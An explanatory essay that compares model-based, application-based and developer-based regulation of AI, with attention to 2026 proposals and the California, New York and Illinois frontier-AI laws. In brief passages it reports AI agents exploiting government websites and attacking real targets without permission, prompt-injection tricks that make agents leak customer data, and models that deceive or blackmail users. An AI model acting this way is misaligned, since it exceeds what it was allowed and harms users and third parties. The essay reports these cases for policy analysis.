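At least 91 percent of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. The EU's rules now include several of the popular measures, such as risk assessment and serious incident reporting. Most of the experts supported independent audits for each of the four risks, including bias, which fits the view that some everyday harms are worth addressing in the model itself.

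These figures are opinions and don't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it, which excludes most of the ways such rules fail in practice. Only 7.9 percent of the sample, or six people, came from industry, and the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Uuk and colleagues list potential response bias and too few industry experts among the study's limits.

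The survey asked only what developers should do, not whether the same effort would achieve more if hospitals, employers or banks made it. Whistleblower protection and risk committees are duties of a company and don't depend on the properties of any one model. The results support putting duties on developers, but a law could do that without using a model's capabilities or training compute as the trigger.

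### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is a recent version of this position, written by the head of a company that would be regulated. Amodei argues that careful developers and good government can make the dangers of AI much smaller. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards, and the risk of people losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can examine what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong.

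He therefore proposes that US legislation include five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other matters of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
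- Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The essay suggests 60 to 90 days at first.
- Legislation would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

These proposals go well beyond the EU's rules, which let a provider release a model without waiting for permission. Most of them make sense only if danger can arise before release, and they would do little for a job applicant whom a hiring tool treats unfairly. They also mix two triggers. A new model triggers the risk assessments, but the duty to admit evaluators applies to a company because it is a frontier company, which is closer to developer-based regulation.

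Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted some of the ideas on its own, including a 14-day wait before each new model works on improving capabilities. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators but wants a pause and an international agreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If they are roughly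 right, the wait would give regulators a little more time but would not change the situation much.

Lifland also thinks contested judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the public's interest. Such judgement calls are a difficulty for any model regulation that goes beyond disclosure, because someone must decide from imperfect tests whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

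### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. Companies that make many small, customised models would have to pay these costs repeatedly. A €5 million compliance bill is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns €10 billion and 50 percent for one that earns €10 million.

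Part of Sacks's complaint is about the threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026, which treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. EconoTimes reports his objection that this is about a hundred times below the leading models, so the costs would reach small developers. The suspicion is easy to understand because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company asking everyone to slow down is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

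The best reply is that a company's motives do not settle whether its proposal is good, and better drafting could answer most of Sacks's objection. He has said that some ideas in the October draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could set a higher threshold and raise it as the leading models grow. It could also protect firms that customise existing models, as the Commission does with its one-third threshold for fine-tuning.

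The November proposals would also bind Anthropic itself. They don't include broad preemption, which would stop states from passing stricter laws, or any weakening of companies' liability for harm, though a company looking for legal protection would probably ask for both. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing both. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability can make a company careful, but it compensates people only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

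This reply works less well for the October draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and says it would arguably make the release of a dangerous model legally harder to stop. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft.

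Sacks fears that broad rules will crush start-ups, while Hashim fears rules so weak that they protect Anthropic from stricter ones. The draft could have both faults if its threshold is too low and its duties are too light. Both worry about companies writing the rules they must follow, which can happen whether the rules apply to models, applications or developers.

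## The case for regulating applications

Advocates of application-based regulation think the law should concentrate on what people do with AI models, because testing a model by itself cannot show whether people will do harm with it. They would object to relying on such tests even if regulators wrote them all without the companies' involvement.

The best-known version of this argument is Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They were responding to developers who try to prevent misuse through model training, and to lawmakers looking for the amount of training compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

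### The phishing example

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open a file, as ordinary emails from managers do every day. It is an attack only because the file is harmful, and the attacker has no reason to show the file to the model.

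Whether the email does harm therefore depends on facts outside it, which the model doesn't have. Its developer can either train it to refuse to write ordinary emails or accept that it will write some phishing emails.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 identically worded requests for an urgent email about a deadline, 990 from honest users and 10 from criminals. Refusing every request stops the criminals but turns away 990 honest users. Refusing half of them at random turns away about 495 honest users and still produces about five phishing emails. Any rule based only on the wording will refuse the same share of both groups, so stricter training cannot improve the trade-off.

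Narayanan and Kapoor extended the example in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. An attacker might use AI to scan social media, pick targets, write the messages and exploit the accounts that victims give access to. Each task also has innocent uses, and only the attacker's own software connects the tasks.

Advocates of regulating applications conclude that the main defences against phishing belong where attacks reach their targets. Email services can scan messages, browsers can block malicious sites, and employers can train their staff. These defences work whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email, and people have had decades to improve them.

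The essay makes similar points about weapons and disinformation. Someone trying to make a biological weapon must obtain materials, keep cells alive in a lab and spread the result, and most of their questions along the way would be ordinary ones about biology. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

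Phishing is a very favourable example for this argument, because nearly everyone who wants help with an email is honest. Far fewer people ask how to make a particular virus spread more easily, and many of the honest ones work at institutions that a developer could check. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers verify a user's identity or employer, which is harder to fake than a story typed into a chat window, and use the result to decide which sensitive answers to unlock.

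In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against giving models extensive access to users' personal information, since this creates new security risks. But an identity check needs much less access. They also say that a company running a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model. They want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Developers often host the most advanced closed models themselves, so they would still have to meet these standards, even though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that refusals by the model can achieve only so much.

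### The exceptions they admit

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly confine the argument to misuse, which includes students getting a model to do their homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They leave aside people who rely on bad legal or medical advice, and accept that studying models makes sense in those cases. Their argument is therefore weaker for the unfair hiring tool described earlier, although that tool is a standard case for application rules.

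They also accept that some kinds of misuse are exceptions. Some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it, and they think it is important to train models to refuse to make it. They put copyrighted text that a model has memorised in the same category.

The essay originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception. A reader pointed out that the model has no information about consent, so these images fit the general argument. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and changed the text, but added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

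This correction is only a footnote, but it narrows the argument. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context to judge a request, then missing context doesn't rule out safeguards in the model. Whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends on how many honest users lose something, how much they lose, and how bad the harm would be. A legislator could therefore accept the whole phishing argument and still want models to refuse detailed help with pathogens.

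### Marginal risk and early warning

A model with harmful uses may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want regulators to look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other tools, given current defences. If 4 percent of phishing attempts succeed without a new model and 5 percent succeed with its help, the marginal risk is one percentage point. A better email filter could remove that increase without any change to the model.

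They were part of a large group of researchers who used this method to assess openly released models. The group found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. The low estimate applied to the models of early 2024, well before Anthropic judged Mythos too good at finding software flaws to release, so a regulator would have to repeat the comparison for each generation of models.

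Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a trend. If the success rate starts at 4 percent and each of the next ten models raises it by one point, every release looks minor, but the rate reaches 14 percent. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model's success rate with the rate at a fixed date.

Narayanan and Kapoor support testing models to find out what attackers can now do with the best ones available, for example whether AI can run a whole cyberattack, from choosing a victim to hiding the traces. The results would give defenders early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor object to asking whether someone could misuse a model, since the answer is always yes.

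They want outsiders to lead these tests because developers have little reason to be thorough. When a tester finds that a model gives a dangerous answer, the developer can train the answer away and avoid bad press. But if a tester builds a powerful hacking tool around the model, the developer may be unable to stop others from doing the same, and must then admit to releasing the model anyway.

This is fairly close to the EU's requirement that the most advanced models be evaluated with adversarial testing. The remaining disagreement is over what should follow the evaluation. Supporters of model rules would have the developer reduce the risk or hold the model back, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly have other people strengthen their defences. They admit that this puts a great cost on the rest of society and that the law has no way to make developers pay their share.

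### How much disagreement remains

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to put safeguards in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. He considers blanket statements against either approach unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that they didn't consider training or testing models useless, and they make exceptions for cases where a safeguard in the model makes sense. They and O'Keefe disagree less than their titles suggest. The main difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor would by default look for safeguards outside the model first, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. This matters more to a legislator than to an engineer, because a law has to assign duties before anyone knows all the cases.

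Some recent advocates of rules for applications also stop short of rejecting rules for models. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, considers managing risks in the industries that use AI as important as managing the risks of frontier models. She argues that developers cannot and should not manage these risks alone. A supporter of the EU's systemic-risk tier could agree with both claims.

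### From safe models to resilience

By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had turned the argument into a broader policy. They contrast resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm, with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can get powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they say regulators are right to emphasise the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They also favour whistleblower protection and duties to report harmful incidents, and some of these duties would fall on developers.

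Part of their objection to nonproliferation is that it would make many products depend on the same models. If only a few companies can build powerful models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in every product that runs on it. They compare this with the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is close to systemic risk in the financial sense, and nonproliferation would increase it despite being meant to reduce danger.

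*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the risks could justify stopping companies from selling some AI products. It argues that openly released models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open models too, and then keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap between open and closed models at about six months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer expect to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users.

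In the 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They admit that governments have done little to build the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

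The benefit of delaying a model by a few months depends on how quickly defenders act. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send users the update within days, but a hospital may keep old software for years. If the hospital won't act in time, a six-month delay only postpones the attack. But the hospital's slowness is also a problem for the resilience policy, which relies on it to act.

### Rules that follow the use

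Advocates of application rules do not all want the same law. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* distinguishes rules for each expected use of AI, such as in classrooms or insurance, from rules on conduct, which apply whatever technology someone uses. Under conduct rules, fraud is illegal with or without a chatbot, and lawmakers only need to fill gaps in existing law. The investment firm a16z takes a similar position, though it invests in AI companies and so benefits from light rules on developers.

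In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that listing a whole field such as hiring as "high-risk" may be a mistake, because one hiring tool decides who gets the job while another only converts scanned pages into text. The AI Act partly allows for this by exempting some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects to relying on pre-release tests because a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes that companies instead run a safety management system that keeps evaluating the AI in real use. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends that deployers assess the risks of particular uses rather than "systemic risks". A hospital can check whether a triage tool misses heart attacks among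 its own patients, but it has no good way to assess what the underlying model might do to society.

Such duties are fair only if the company that carries them can examine the model. While EU lawmakers were still debating general-purpose models, Engler (2022) proposed a way to provide that access in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*. A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use would have to give the company building the product the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. That company would then take full responsibility for the product.

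In the hiring example, the software firm currently sends CVs to the developer's servers and pays for each one, so extensive testing is expensive. With its own copy of the model, the firm could run as many tests as it liked, remove parts of the model or retrain it. Regulators would need to deal with only one company. Engler's plan would also avoid having to define a general-purpose model, because it would cover every pre-trained model in a high-risk use.

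Engler's proposal has become harder to carry out since 2022. A small recruitment firm could hardly afford the computers to run one of today's largest models, let alone work out why it ranks one CV above another. Every copy would also give thieves another chance to steal the parameters, which the EU now requires developers of the most advanced models to protect. The Act's requirement for a written agreement on information and technical access is a weaker but probably more practical version of Engler's idea.

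### What safety engineers do

Safety engineers have assessed products in their intended setting since the mid-20th century. McDermid, Jia and Habli call this downstream safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). The engineer starts from a hazard, such as a medical pump delivering the wrong dose, works back to the faults that could cause it, and adds controls until the risk is acceptable. Upstream safety, the paper's term for the large AI developers' approach, starts from a model's abilities and mostly leaves out the setting.

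One example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineer limits the force it can use. In a factory it mainly endangers the workers who maintain it, so the engineer may care most about being able to switch off its autonomy before anyone approaches. An engineer who tested the robot without knowing where it would work could not tell which control to choose.

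Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know what it will go into. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* recounts that the AI researcher Andrew Ng likes to compare models with electric motors, and McDermid and colleagues describe this problem with a real motor. One of them advised on an electric-car motor that might drive each wheel separately, only the rear axle, or some other combination. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

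Even so, McDermid and colleagues want to combine the two approaches. Tests of a model could reveal general ways it fails, and product engineers could then check what each failure would mean in their setting. For instance, a model may do worse when conditions differ from its training data. The engineer of a self-driving car trained in France would ask whether German road signs differ enough to make it drive unsafely.

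Assessing one product at a time can miss failures that AI models share. A company might use one model to check another's work, but if both learned from the same data, they may make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The company could easily overlook this risk without information from the models' developers, because downstream analysis needs "visibility of the design". Aircraft makers have that visibility for their own aircraft, but a firm that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't.

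### The fear for open models

Many developers of open models support rules on applications because they think rules on models would make their work illegal. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm. If a law required such a guarantee, the public could use models only through a company's restricted service.

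Howard (2024), an AI researcher, develops the point in *What policy makers need to know about AI* while criticising SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. Howard distinguishes releasing a model, or giving others its weights and code, from deploying it in a working system. A developer can add filters and human oversight to a system it runs, but once it releases the weights, anyone can change the model's behaviour within hours on a modest computer.

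Howard shows how easily a model's behavior can be changed by comparing Qwen 2, a Chinese model, with a version that someone else had trained further for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The original answered that Taiwan had never been a country, while the altered version called it a sovereign state whose status was in dispute. The change is far too small to make the person who altered the model responsible for it under either the EU's one-third threshold or the bill's 25 percent threshold.

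Howard concludes from this that no developer could show a model to be safe before releasing it, so a law requiring such proof would ban open releases of frontier models. Companies that only sell access would keep their business, but outside researchers would lose the weights they need to study how models work. Howard would instead regulate deployment, including deployment inside the company that built the model, which would cover some of the pre-release dangers that worry supporters of model rules.

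The conclusion is right about a law that requires proof of safety, but a law could instead require developers to test for a few severe hazards, publish the results and compare the model with others already available for download. Most open models would probably pass. Developers may also have more options than Howard assumes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on risk governance cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that changing the training data can be highly effective against some harms from open models.

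In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech under American law, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

Mowshowitz makes the opposing case in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that a law cannot let anyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. That seems correct for any model that adds a catastrophic ability, because nobody can recall published weights. But many open models add no such ability, and restricting them would prevent little harm.

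### Harms with no deploying business

A rule for employers does not cover a person who downloads a model and uses it to harass a neighbour. The Center for AI Policy objects that regulating AI industry by industry fails to address systems that escape human control, or misuse that spans many kinds of activity. Engler accepted a version of this objection in 2022. He called the results of cheap and widespread access "proliferation harms" and admitted that his plan would probably make them slightly worse, though he thought rules for models would not prevent them either.

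The answer from Narayanan and Kapoor is that an attack usually has to pass through some business, even if no business is using the AI. How well this works varies from case to case:

| Harm | Who could stop it without changing the model | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | Email services and browser makers | Messages on channels that nobody scans |
| A home-made pathogen | Companies that sell DNA and lab equipment | Advice to an expert who already has the materials |
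| Sexual images made on a home computer | Websites that host the images | Images that people pass around privately |
| An AI agent attacking a website on its own initiative | The organisation running the agent | Damage done before anyone notices |

Criminal law also applies to the people in the first three rows, but the police have to find them, and punishment comes after the harm. For pathogens, the essays recommend stronger checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Those checks would help against every would-be attacker, with or without AI, which makes them attractive even to people who also want models tested.

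The phishing argument concerns people with bad intentions, so an agent that misbehaves on its own is a different problem. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) cite Anthropic's report that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. They conclude that nobody can get firm guarantees from the technology, so governments and companies should put guardrails around its use. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents working on a hacking exercise sometimes targeted real people and organisations without permission.

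Rules on use can help here, since someone decided to connect the agent to the internet and could have restricted its access. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on less important tasks before trusting it with critical ones. But an agent can damage other people's computers while doing a minor task for its owner. The owner may not foresee this, and the victims have no say in how carefully anyone tests the agent. Testing the model beforehand might warn both the owner and the victims.

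## The case for regulating the developer, and the American laws

Testing a model can show what an AI agent might do to people's computers, but not whether the company that built the agent vets its staff, guards its research or lets the agent run unsupervised on the company's own network. Advocates of developer-based regulation therefore think the law should start with the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this argument in detail in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They focus on frontier AI, the most advanced systems at any given time, and estimate that five to ten American companies build it. They leave aside narrower software, such as a program that processes insurance claims, and accept that rules for models and for uses still have a role.

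### What a company can do wrong

If a developer discovered a training method that makes models far more capable, and a foreign government stole it, that government could build powerful models without taking any of the developer's models. Rules about how the developer handles its models would not prevent this. A legislature could try to describe the methods that companies must protect, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the description might itself reveal valuable secrets.

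In other examples from their paper, a company might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or its managers might secretly abolish an internal check meant to catch such people.

Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a sophisticated agent that knows nothing unpublished about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has some of that knowledge but can do much less with it. An evaluator who tests each model alone may find neither alarming, but the company decides whether the two work together. A similar problem arises when a developer runs hundreds of small models in parallel, none of which took enough compute to cross a legal threshold.

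A developer might also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets. The risk then depends partly on the staff, trading strategies and other software that the developer combines with the model.

Rules for models can cover some of this. The AI Act's security duty, for example, extends to the model's physical infrastructure. The stolen training method is harder to cover because it is neither a model nor physical infrastructure.

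Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that an AI system's reach can create risk. If hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on one system, an attacker could hide instructions on web pages that trick its agents into revealing customers' data. This could harm many businesses at once, even if the model had no ability that would worry a weapons expert. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to the systemic risk of large financial institutions, so their use of the term is much closer to bankers' than to the AI Act's. They would regulate AI developers as whole companies, as American law does with many banks, rather than product by product, as it does with drugs.

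### Why they reject the model and the use as targets

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute will keep identifying the riskiest models. Even with a better measure, they think, it would be hard to define "new model" in a law that requires a report on each one, because developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and add software to them. A broad definition would require a report after every minor adjustment, and a narrow one could miss a major change.

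They suggest that a covered company should instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would report sooner if it made a major decision likely to bring a big gain in ability or a serious new risk. Nobody would need to decide whether the result was a new model, an update or a new product. This would reduce the problem of definition but not remove it, because somebody would still have to decide which decisions are major.

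Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a model's users are badly placed to deal with the most worrying risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a hospital that buys it will probably not notice. The user may even be the victim, for instance if the model blackmails them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect rules on use to be more burdensome than rules on developers, because they apply to far more businesses. Their main example is a Texas bill, HB 1709.

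These are reasons to supplement application rules more than to abandon them. The hospital may not be able to detect hidden deception, but it can decide whether the model may change a prescription without a doctor's approval.

### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan include sample wording for a statute. It would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research towards models that match or surpass typical human thinking across a wide range of tasks. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another or count only spending on compute.

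A company usually knows whether it will spend $1 billion this year, and a legislator with no technical training can understand the question. Small firms would be exempt, so a regulator with few experts could concentrate on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would need to update the trigger less often.

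One objection to regulating developers is that a small firm can build something dangerous. Suppose a firm spends $30 million training a model on biological data, and the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The firm would be far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that developer rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, though they think society would still need such rules for the leading companies. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

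The sample wording has another gap. A company that spent $2 billion in 2026 and then stopped its research would be covered in 2027 but not in 2028, even if millions of people still used its models. An easy fix would be to keep the duties in place for as long as the company offers those models.

The trigger can also cover a harmless company. A company that spends $1.2 billion trying to catch up, and produces only mediocre chatbots, would have the same duties as the market leader. A carmaker that spends $3 billion on self-driving software would not be covered, since that software is not meant for a wide range of tasks. How much such mistakes matter depends on what the law requires. Publishing a safety policy would be a small burden for the mediocre company. At the other extreme, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing, oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, which would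 be very wasteful for a company whose models threaten nobody.

A developer might also try to avoid the trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar schemes in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, for example by treating companies under common control as one. The attempt would probably be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

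Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a statute could cover any company that has trained one very large model and then regulate the company's wider conduct. They think this hybrid of model-based and company-based regulation could be a sensible intermediate step. Several American states now have laws of roughly this kind, although California began with a bill that depended on the model alone.

### SB 1047 and the veto

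The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

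The $100 million condition was a late addition. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one of that size from 2024. The second criterion would have brought in smaller models as training methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers replaced that criterion with the cost condition, so a model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds. As computing became cheaper, more models above 10²⁶ operations would have fallen below the cost threshold and no longer been covered.

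Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's main examples were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
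- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute thresholds.

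The duty to prevent critical harm extended to modified copies of a model. Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) argued, much as Howard did, that this came close to banning large open models. A company like Meta might have decided that publishing the weights was too risky.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

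These two objections call for different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, California needs a better way to identify dangerous models and might have to regulate more of them, whereas if the danger depends on the setting, it needs rules for how models are used. Newsom's complaint that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" seems overstated. The main duties fell on the developer, and a shop that used the model to answer emails would have had no duties under the bill.

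Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Supporters of the bill thought it was a mistake to wait for such evidence. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a press release from the California State Senate.

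### Three states, two triggers

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the company. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from affiliated companies. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

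New York's RAISE Act is almost the same as California's law, and the final version takes much of its wording from it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law.

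Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies yearly independent audits as the law's main advance over the other two. All three states use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

They also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or release of a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

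The definition leaves out many harms. Thousands of unfair hiring decisions don't qualify, because they are not a single incident and injure nobody physically. If a hacker plans a cyberattack with a model's advice and directs every step, the attack doesn't fit the second category, because a person is overseeing it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure. New York's law also states that a fall in share prices is not property damage, so a model that set off a stock-market crash might not count, although that would be close to what a banking regulator means by systemic risk.

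The three laws also treat marginal risk differently than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The laws exclude the risk from information that is already publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer can rely on the exclusion if a textbook contains the same advice on making a weapon, but not if the only other source is a rival's model that anyone can download.

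A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The states differ mainly on timing and supervision:

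| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
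| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

All three states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to pay the new office's costs and, if they are privately held, to disclose anyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so the law serves partly as a register of these companies.

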